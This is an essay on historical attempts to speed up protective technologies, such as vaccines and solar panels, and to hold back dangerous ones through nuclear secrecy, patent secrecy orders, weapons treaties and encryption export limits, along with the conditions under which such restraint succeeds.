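A Covid-19 vaccine would very probably have existed by early 2021 even without Operation Warp Speed. Chinese and Russian institutes had vaccines in use by the end of 2020 without American money. But without the program, fewer Americans would have received an effective vaccine that winter, and Moderna's would have come later. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14 million to 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, so getting vaccines a few months earlier mattered a great deal.

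### Why money has not produced an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Forty-two years later there is no licensed vaccine. For much of the 2010s, funders spent around $800 million a year on the search, far more than they spent on Ebola vaccines before 2014. A successful product would also have had a huge market in rich and poor countries.

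The obstacle to an HIV vaccine is biological. Most people recovered from Covid-19, but almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, so researchers have no natural recovery to imitate. HIV also mutates quickly, and it inserts itself into the DNA of the cells it infects, which leaves a vaccine little time to act. In the most encouraging large trial, conducted in Thailand and reported in 2009, a vaccine reduced infections by 31 percent. Researchers tested a modified version in South Africa but stopped in 2020 because it did not work.

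Finkelstein left HIV out of her study because policy towards it kept changing, so her estimates do not cover the hardest case. She found that a larger market mainly affected clinical trials, which suggests why a promise to buy an HIV vaccine would not have been enough, since companies had no workable one ready to test.

Yet money did produce other ways to prevent HIV infection. Since 2012, people at risk have been able to take daily pills that stop the virus from establishing itself. In a trial of the injectable drug lenacapavir that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who received it twice a year became infected. A vaccine would probably be cheaper and last longer. Still, if the goal is to protect uninfected people from HIV, sponsors have achieved much of it through a method that few people expected in 1984. HIV research also helped with Covid-19, because the NIH ran its 2020 vaccine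 trials partly through clinics and staff it had assembled for HIV.

### The 2025 cancellation of mRNA projects

Sponsors can also withdraw. In May 2025 the US government cancelled a contract with Moderna worth about $766 million, mainly for a bird flu vaccine. On 5 August the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few late-stage contracts finish but said it would start no new ones. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu".

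That reason is weak. Protection against catching Covid-19 did fade within months, but the vaccines were valuable because they greatly reduced severe illness and death. Kennedy's decision also gave up a faster way to make vaccines. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that growing flu vaccine in chicken eggs would take 14 months to supply about 2 billion people, while mRNA factories could supply everyone within a year. This is a forecast and assumes the factories exist.

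Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, citing opposition from American officials, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). CEPI gave Moderna $54 million to continue work on its bird flu vaccine, about 7 percent of the value of the cancelled contract. Private investors are unlikely to supply the rest, because nobody buys bird flu vaccine until there is a pandemic, as KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* explains.

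Researchers also told Undark that investors had become cautious and that students were reconsidering their careers. The researchers depend on this funding themselves, and nobody has yet measured either effect. Weissman said that China now far outspends the United States on mRNA, and Britain has also increased its support. If these programmes grow, the cancellation may have more effect on which country has mRNA vaccines first than on when they arrive.

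Other parts of the field have continued. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, but it reversed its decision within two weeks, and its advisers later supported the vaccine unanimously. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Can mRNA research survive the Trump administration?*, the projects cancelled in August 2025 included a Moderna vaccine against Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. A year later, Moderna was testing its Bundibugyo vaccine with funding from CEPI. Moderna might have moved faster if the Marburg project had continued, but there is no direct evidence of a delay.

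The cancellations may also make future purchase promises less effective. If a company thinks there is a one in four chance that a government will break a $2 billion promise, the promise is worth at most $1.5 billion to the company. The government would have to offer a third more to get the same effort.

### How solar panels found their first buyers

Solar power took much longer, and no single sponsor paid for all of it. In 1954 Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon cell that turned about 6 percent of sunlight into electricity. The cells were far too expensive for ordinary use, but satellites had few other ways to get power for years at a time. Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit in 1958. In the 1970s oil companies and coastguards bought panels for offshore platforms and navigation buoys so they wouldn't have to keep sending people out to replace batteries. Japanese companies put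 tiny cells in pocket calculators.

These buyers wanted electricity in places that were hard to supply, and had no plan to replace coal. Governments began trying to replace it after oil prices rose in 1973. The United States funded research and bought successive batches of panels to improve quality and lower costs, then cut the programme in the 1980s. Japan continued its programme and from 1994 subsidised panels on house roofs.

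Germany created a much larger market. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. This "feed-in tariff" started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt hour, several times what households paid for electricity, and all customers shared the cost through their bills. Owners earned money only for the electricity they delivered, so they had a reason to choose panels that worked. Later installations received a lower price, which pressed manufacturers to cut costs. In several years between 2004 and 2010, Germany installed about half or more of the world's new solar capacity.

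Chinese companies supplied a growing share of the solar panels. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001, and it became one of the first of these companies to export on a large scale. Chinese manufacturers bought production equipment from Europe and the United States, borrowed cheaply with the help of local governments, and built much larger factories. The German company Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary followed in 2013. German customers had paid to make solar power cheap, but by 2021 China had more than 80 percent of world capacity at every main stage of panel production.

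### The learning curve

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever produced has doubled. If P₀ is the price when cumulative output is Q₀, the price at cumulative output Q is P = P₀(Q/Q₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative output is 1,024 times as large and the price is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the original.

Early doublings of total production need few panels, so even the small demand from satellites and buoys could matter. But the total cost of making a technology competitive depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls with each doubling. Suppose the world has made 1 gigawatt of panels, they cost $5 a watt, and buyers will pay only $1. A sponsor covers the difference on every panel until the price reaches $1.

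| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3 | about 40,000-fold | $7.1 trillion |
| 20% | 7.2 | about 150-fold | $64 billion |
| 30% | 4.5 | about 23-fold | $15 billion |

A few rich countries could afford the subsidy at a 20 percent learning rate, but at 10 percent it would cost more than a hundred times as much. Nobody knows a new technology's learning rate in advance, and the success of solar subsidies doesn't guarantee that subsidies would work for another technology.

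### Did sales make panels cheap, or did cheap panels sell?

The table is based on the assumption that producing more panels causes the price to fall. A learning curve cannot establish this, because people also buy more panels when the price falls for some other reason, such as steady progress in the laboratory. If such progress cut the price by 8.5 percent a year regardless of how many panels people bought, and cumulative output grew by 32 percent a year, output would double every two and a half years and the price would fall by 20 percent with each doubling. The graph would show a perfect learning curve even though production had no effect on the price.

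In 2013 Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two explanations on 62 technologies and found that they predicted costs about equally well, because output had usually grown at a steady rate. Forecasters can therefore use either one, but a government deciding whether to subsidise sales needs to know which is right, because extra sales would lower the price under only one of them.

Data from the Second World War help separate the effect of production experience on costs from that of other progress over time, because armies ordered aircraft and weapons to fight the war, not because prices had fallen. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American production records from those years and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. Aircraft and weapons differ from solar panels, but this is some of the best evidence that demand itself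 can lower costs.

In 2018, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik calculated how much factors such as the amount of silicon, the efficiency of the cell and the size of the factory had contributed to the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. Research was the most important cause over the whole period, and larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Workers getting better with practice contributed much less. The researchers attributed about 60 percent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, since growing sales led companies to build bigger factories and pay for their own research. That attribution involves judgement, because nobody recorded why each company invested.

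Panel prices also did not follow costs closely. In the mid-2000s German demand grew faster than the supply of purified silicon, and panels stopped getting cheaper for several years. Prices then collapsed when new silicon plants opened and Spain cut its subsidies in 2008. Someone judging the German policy in 2007 could have concluded that it had failed.

Deployment therefore caused a large part of the fall in solar panel prices, but not all of it. If half of the yearly percentage decline would have happened anyway, a fall that took 40 years would have taken 80 without any subsidised market.

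### Earlier than what?

Natural diseases are not technologies, so on the first of the four tests most vaccines must be compared with an outbreak. Ervebo came too late for the 2014 Ebola outbreak but was ready when Ebola broke out again in 2018. The Covid-19 vaccines came after the pandemic began, but Operation Warp Speed shortened the time people spent unprotected. Solar power, like the CFC substitutes, came after the technology it replaces, so subsidies could change the order mainly in poorer countries that had not yet built all the power stations they will need. Coal still supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024.

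Most of the sponsors intended the result. CEPI and Operation Warp Speed existed to make vaccines available sooner, and the German politicians behind the 2000 law wanted to make solar power competitive. But they took up technologies that other people had started developing for other reasons. Feldmann was not looking for a vaccine, and the engineers who bought solar cells for Vanguard 1 were not thinking about the climate.

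The strongest evidence of what would have happened without funding comes from products that went unused for lack of a buyer. Geisbert's Ebola vaccine sat unused until an epidemic created a buyer, and his Bundibugyo vaccine sat unused even longer, so money was clearly what was missing. The HIV vaccine is the opposite case, because funding has not been enough to produce one. Solar power falls between them. Without the German tariffs, research would have continued, but companies would have had much less reason to build large factories.

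The effects have also lasted for different lengths of time. World solar installations kept growing after Germany sharply cut its feed-in tariffs in 2012, because the factories already existed and panels had become cheap enough for other countries to buy. Preparedness for epidemics declines as doses expire and trained teams move to other work, so Gavi has to keep paying for the emergency stockpile of Ebola vaccine that it helped set up in 2021, even in years when nobody needs it.

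## Bans, secrecy and refusal: technologies that states tried to hold back

Governments and scientists have tried to slow technologies by keeping discoveries secret, prohibiting weapons and products, and refusing to fund or adopt inventions that other people wanted. Paying for a vaccine or a solar panel, by contrast, does not slow the technology it is meant to counter. A secret lasts until somebody repeats the discovery or steals it. A prohibition fails when somebody breaks it unnoticed or finds a way around it, and a refusal to fund matters only until another funder appears.

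### Keeping nuclear fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to restrict nuclear research before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1935, as a refugee in Britain, he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. In *Scientists with a secret*, Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable. They were right about the version he was then considering.

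The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made Szilard's fear realistic, if each split released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing that physicists stop publishing. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's group assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they reported that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia University but agreed to hold back their papers.

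Szilard's allies then cabled a detailed plan to Paris and London. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

Joliot refused, and the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to one letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several other reasons. The French group believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding, and thought a bomb was many years away. They also did not expect every laboratory to keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

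On 22 April 1939 Joliot and his colleagues published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the plan to keep such results secret nearly succeeded. But even if Joliot had agreed to it, the secrecy would have lasted only until a German laboratory made the same measurement. Few laboratories could do so in early 1939, which suggests a delay of months rather than years.

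Self-censorship worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection to fission published the first step of that process. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled American publication on the subject, without government help.

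### Did the secrecy delay a German bomb?

Weart suggested that Fermi's carbon measurement could have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany's main problem was its materials. Werner Heisenberg had already calculated that pure carbon would absorb about as few neutrons as Fermi later measured. But the best graphite German industry made in quantity had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, compared with about 1.4 for the purest American graphite.

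The Americans owed much of that purity to an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of all kinds of coke. By February 1942 German army officials knew that their graphite contained boron but thought it practically impossible to make anything purer. Knowing Fermi's result might have encouraged them to look harder, but they would still have needed better coke.

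Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. They think it might have produced a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. The paper from Berkeley came out at that time, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker saw its implications. In a February 1942 report, the army praised the new element as a possible explosive, but nobody had done any technical work on it. Although the secret got out, the German project did not speed up.

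The historian Wellerstein (2013) also warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the lack of a German bomb is not strong evidence that Allied secrecy worked. Secrecy can even alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained the American design, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy.

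### Patents under secrecy orders

From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep an invention secret, and could withhold their patent for as long as the order lasted. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, and they affected about one application in 25. The orders covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other things. At the end of November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

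The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to secrecy to measure its effects. He identified 6,353 patents that had been under secrecy orders, excluding those from the Manhattan Project. Officials had picked the more important inventions, so comparing these patents directly with others would be misleading. Gross instead compared the secret patents with one another by filing date, since an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He used patents that were never secret to adjust for differences between years and fields.

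Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited later. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Long secrecy apparently prevented some early follow-up work, but other inventors did eventually build on these inventions.

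To find out whether the information had stayed secret, Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary patents, but use of the words from secret patents jumped that year. He also searched DuPont's product catalogues for new chemical terms. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

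Gross's study is the best measurement of what secrecy does to a technology, and it shows that secrecy delayed public knowledge and commercial use by several years. It doesn't show that secrecy delayed Germany's or Japan's access to any technology, because spies don't publish what they learn and foreign engineers could invent the same things, as German engineers did with radar. Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and Gross could still detect this effect in the late 1950s.

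### Treaties against weapons

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sandberg notes that the Red Cross praised it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. A Chinese company was already offering such a laser for sale, and the US Army was developing another. But armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to aim and measure distance, and they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Some armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Sandberg sees these as a partial way around the protocol, though they could also count as a less harmful substitute.

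The ban on hostile weather modification had even less to restrain. American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos from 1967 to 1972 to try to wash out supply routes with rain, but nobody established how much extra rain the seeding caused. A 1977 convention prohibited military changes to the environment that had widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Sandberg reports that militarily useful weather control still does not exist.

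Biological weapons worked at least well enough for large states to invest in them. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, signed it, and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, so other countries suspected violations but had little proof.

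The United States complied with the treaty, but this restraint was fairly easy for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. The treaty may still have discouraged smaller states, and Sandberg thinks the taboo against these weapons has reduced their spread. Nobody can say by how much, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government has no programme or has hidden one well.

### Nuclear weapons programmes that stopped

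Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they work and many governments have wanted them. President Kennedy spoke of the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, which the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in the Taipei Times (2025) as a prediction of about 25. A 1963 Defense Department forecast put the total at twelve (Knox and Squassoni 2021). There are nine today, so non-proliferation appears to have stopped 16 countries from getting nuclear weapons if the forecast of 25 is the baseline, or three if the forecast of twelve is.

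Counting what governments did is more reliable. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the evidence country by country and found that 31 states had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. (A second summary of the paper gives 16 launches.) By the first count, 14 states went no further than exploring, twice as many as the seven that launched a programme but did not acquire deliverable weapons.

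Researchers disagree about what stopped the others. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers give the main credit to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promised not to build nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* is more sceptical about the early years, calling the treaty "more signal than barrier" in a passage that Bunk reprints. At first, the treaty lacked effective verification, and several countries with active programmes stayed out.

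Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear weapons spread when countries compete to sell nuclear technology, and that the United States and the Soviet Union worked to prevent that competition. Kincade argues that domestic politics mattered at least as much. Argentina and Brazil, for example, gave up their presumed programmes after civilian governments replaced military ones. Scheinman (2021), who describes those cases, adds that it is hard to generalise from so few countries.

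Two cases show that outside pressure could be decisive. In 1976 South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to withdraw support. In 1988 Taiwan closed a research reactor under American pressure, after one of its senior nuclear scientists had revealed the country's weapons work to the CIA. Both countries had the money, the engineers and a dangerous neighbour, so at least one of them would probably have built a bomb without that pressure.

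Countries also acquired civilian nuclear power without weapons far more often than people had expected. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) explains that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons project easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Governments set up much of this monitoring and threat of sanctions because they expected power stations to lead to bombs, so their prediction partly prevented itself from coming true.

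### Limits on exporting encryption

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, because officials worried about criminals and foreign governments hiding their messages. Companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to search. In 1995 a French researcher did so in eight days using his institutions' spare computing power. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

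Software was very hard to keep inside a country. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. American companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the US government removed most of its limits on encryption exports.

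This policy delayed ordinary use of strong encryption, though it failed to keep it from anyone determined to have it. For several years, most people outside North America had browsers with weak encryption, at a time when shops and banks were moving online. Encryption was the protective technology for those users, so the limits made the order of development worse. The weak versions also outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using weak export-grade keys, which programmers had left in place for old software.

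### Refusing to pay, and declining to clone

Since 1996 US law has prohibited federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but not the research itself. In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin used money from a company to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue. In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on stem cell lines that already existed. Sandberg puts the number of eligible lines at 61, though researchers could eventually obtain only about 21. Some states then paid for the work themselves, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion. The refusal of federal funding made research more awkward and moved some of it elsewhere, but other funders ended most of the delay.

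Scientists also found a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and a year later he and Thomson's group separately did the same with human cells. Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using embryos, but American funding rules did not apply to him. His human experiments also relied on methods that other scientists had developed for growing embryonic stem cells, so a stricter worldwide halt could have delayed the substitute too.

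Human reproductive cloning is a purer case of refusal. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 from 277 attempts, and most countries condemned or banned human cloning soon afterwards. There is still no confirmed human clone. Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because very few people want a clone. Safety is another reason. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy births. A doctor who tried this with people would expect many miscarriages and could go to prison in many countries.

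### Lists of restraint

Two writers on the risks of AI have collected such cases to challenge the idea that people always build what they can. In 2022 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published 17 entries from a longer list, some covering several technologies. They include abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a proposed Soviet computer network, and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He called the work an initial primer and said many of the cases needed further study.

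Maas looked for examples of delay or abandonment instead of drawing a sample, so his list can't show how often restraint happens. Only some of the entries involve people who could have had a technology, had reason to want it, and held back because of its dangers. The flying shuttle arrived late, but nobody decided to delay it. Electric cars lost to petrol ones in the market. The United States put a belt of copper needles into orbit for radio communication in 1963, then lost interest as satellites improved.

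Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses a stricter standard. It lists technologies that she guessed were economically valuable and that people had slowed over concerns about safety or ethics. Its roughly ten entries include nuclear power, fracking, genetic modification, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. According to Grace, US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

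She offered these as guesses, and wondered whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belonged on the list, since they might not be useful. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, has since examined some such cases in more detail. Her list supports the claim that caution often slows valuable technology. It is weaker evidence that the caution was worthwhile, and if she is right about strep A, caution delayed a protective technology in that case.

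### Technologies that few people wanted

The main objection to both lists is that a ban looks successful even if nobody would have used the technology anyway. Imagine 100 bans, 70 of them on technologies that nobody would have adopted in the next 20 years. Of the other 30 bans, ten hold and 20 fail. After 20 years, 80 of the 100 technologies are still unused, but the bans are responsible for only ten of those, or one in eight.

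| Technology | Did it work when the restriction began? | Who wanted it? | Evidence that the restriction mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile weather modification | Barely | Few armies | Weak |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Some armies, not strongly | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union, strongly | Weak, and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Some 31 states at various times | Strong, though the causes are disputed |
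| Strong encryption | Yes | Companies and the public | Strong for a few years' delay in ordinary use abroad |
| Human cloning | Only in animals | Very few people | Weak |

Maas reasonably replies that restraint may be more common than it looks. People remember the weapons that armies built, while cancelled projects get little attention or leave no public record. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, when officials had rejected it because of its risks. This is a reason not to treat the known cases as a complete count. But nobody can count unrecorded cases, and secret programmes that broke a ban are just as easy to miss.

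The objection applies least to nuclear non-proliferation. The weapons worked, and Asterisk reports that about two dozen countries still keep some ability to build them as a hedge. The objection doesn't apply well to the wartime patent orders either, because inventors had already made the inventions and companies wanted to sell them. It applies only partly to blinding lasers, since at least two countries had developed them.

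### What arrived during the delay

Fission secrecy fails the first of the four tests, as the Manhattan Project did, because it concerned which country would have the bomb first. Szilard had no protective technology in mind, and nobody has since invented a reliable defence against nuclear attack. The secrecy passes the second test because he intended the delay. On the third, German records suggest that events would have gone much the same without the secrecy. Any delay had ended by 1949.

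The patent orders were also deliberate, and the evidence for them on the third test is far better than for any other case of secrecy. But officials applied them to protective and dangerous inventions alike, and the delay lasted about five years for the most affected inventions. The orders changed who could use a technology during the war, without favouring technologies that reduce risk.

Nuclear non-proliferation comes closest to changing the order of development, if the order in question is whether a country builds its first bomb before or after others can detect the work. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began wiping surfaces in nuclear plants and analysing the dust, which can reveal traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium. Any government that started a weapons programme after that faced a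 method of detection that Iraq had not faced. The change was deliberate and has lasted three decades. But detection alone does not stop a country from building a bomb. Samples taken in North Korea in 1992 showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and it still tested a bomb in 2006.

The terms of the Biological Weapons Convention fit differential technology development better than those of any other treaty here, because they ban weapons but allow vaccines and other defensive research. But the Soviet Union used civilian research as cover for its weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme, said it had prepared smallpox for use in missiles during the 1980s. Countries had by then stopped vaccinating against smallpox, because the World Health Organization had declared it eradicated in 1980.

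## What decides whether an attempt succeeds

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop a huge secret programme, while the ban on blinding lasers seems to have held. Scholars have proposed several conditions that might explain such differences. They drew most of these conditions from a few dozen well-known cases and then used the same cases as evidence, so the conditions are reasonable hypotheses that nobody has properly tested.

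### Knowing about the harm in time

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is fairly easy to control, he argued, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". By then companies have built factories and customers have changed their habits, so both will resist control.

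Sandberg replies that people can sometimes anticipate harm, as do Sandbrink and colleagues. Sandberg thinks this is easiest when the risk follows from a technology's defining features. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, a scientist who makes a virus more transmissible has made it more dangerous, whatever else they learn from the experiment. Forecasting is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. For example, the steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping a genome private will eventually be almost impossible.

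This reply fails for CFCs, because their stability was a well-known defining feature for decades before anyone saw the danger in it. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, the historian of ozone policy, explains that regulators have coped fairly well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, because a known pollutant behaves the same whichever machine emits it. They have had much more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, even from old products, because scientists sincerely disagree about such a discovery at first, and companies with something to lose can exploit the disagreement.

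Experts can also miss a danger they are looking for. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. Even experts who correctly warn of a danger may not say when it will arrive.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could abandon cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasts. That usually meant small units, short construction times and low fixed costs. Suppose one large plant costs $100 million to build, plus $80 million to replace if it proves a mistake. The same capacity in small units costs $115 million to build, but only $20 million to replace. The small units are cheaper on average if the chance of a mistake is above 25 percent. Collingridge's advice suits power stations,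 but it is little use against an escaped pathogen, which nobody can replace with something else.

### How many people can act alone

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain the unilateralist's curse, in which one person's misjudgement is enough to cause harm that everyone else chose to avoid. If n people each independently have a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 40 percent for ten people at 5 percent each.

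One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 so he could hunt them. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In the mathematical model, each person estimates the value of the action with some random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly sees a benefit 16 percent of the time, and at least one person in a group of four does so about half the time.

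The formula holds only if people make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same evidence and share a bias, they will tend to be wrong together. At the extreme, where they always err together, the chance stays at 5 percent however many people there are. The formula also holds only if one person's decision is enough. That is true of publishing a secret but not of building an atomic bomb, which no single physicist could have done.

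Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share information, hold a vote, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. They cite the recombinant DNA pause as a case in which scientists created a procedure for deciding together. They acknowledge, as an objection to their advice, that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. They accept that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm in the past, when people were too deferential, but they think acting alone is more dangerous in modern science, which rewards being first.

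The same arithmetic helps protective technologies. If twenty funders each have a 5 percent chance of recognising that a vaccine is worth paying for, the chance that at least one of them pays is 64 percent. This is a strong reason to prefer speeding up protective technologies to holding back dangerous ones, since a vaccine project may need only one sponsor, whereas a halt requires everyone to take part.

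The advantage shrinks as a project gets closer to use. A vaccine may need a funder, a manufacturer, an ethics board, a regulator and a government willing to host the trial. If each independently agrees 90 percent of the time, all five agree only 59 percent of the time. A single funder may also be able to afford laboratory work but not a trial of 30,000 people.

### Equipment, demand and a place to enforce the rules

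Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are large, and when many regulators, developers and customers are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

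Restrictions are more likely to succeed when a technology requires expensive equipment, because violations are easier to see and fewer actors can commit them, which lowers n in the formula above. Governments can watch uranium enrichment plants, but they could not keep PGP's code inside the United States. This advantage is smaller when the equipment also has innocent uses, as the Soviet biological programme showed, and it can disappear if the price of the equipment falls far enough, say from $100 million to $10,000.

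Low demand makes a ban easy to maintain, but also means it achieves little, as with human cloning. High demand can defeat even decades of enforcement. Sandberg's example is recreational drugs, which people still make and take despite prohibition. Prohibition has, however, drastically reduced scientific research on these drugs, because researchers work openly and depend on grants and reputations. A badly aimed ban may therefore prevent research on a danger without stopping the people who cause it.

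A substitute weakens demand for a harmful technology while letting people keep the benefit. Electronics companies dropped CFC solvents quickly because they had other ways to get clean circuit boards. Substitution cannot work when people want the technology for the harm it does, as with most weapons. Buyers may also pass over a safe substitute for a more attractive one that is just as risky as the original, a problem Sandberg mentions and HFCs partly illustrate.

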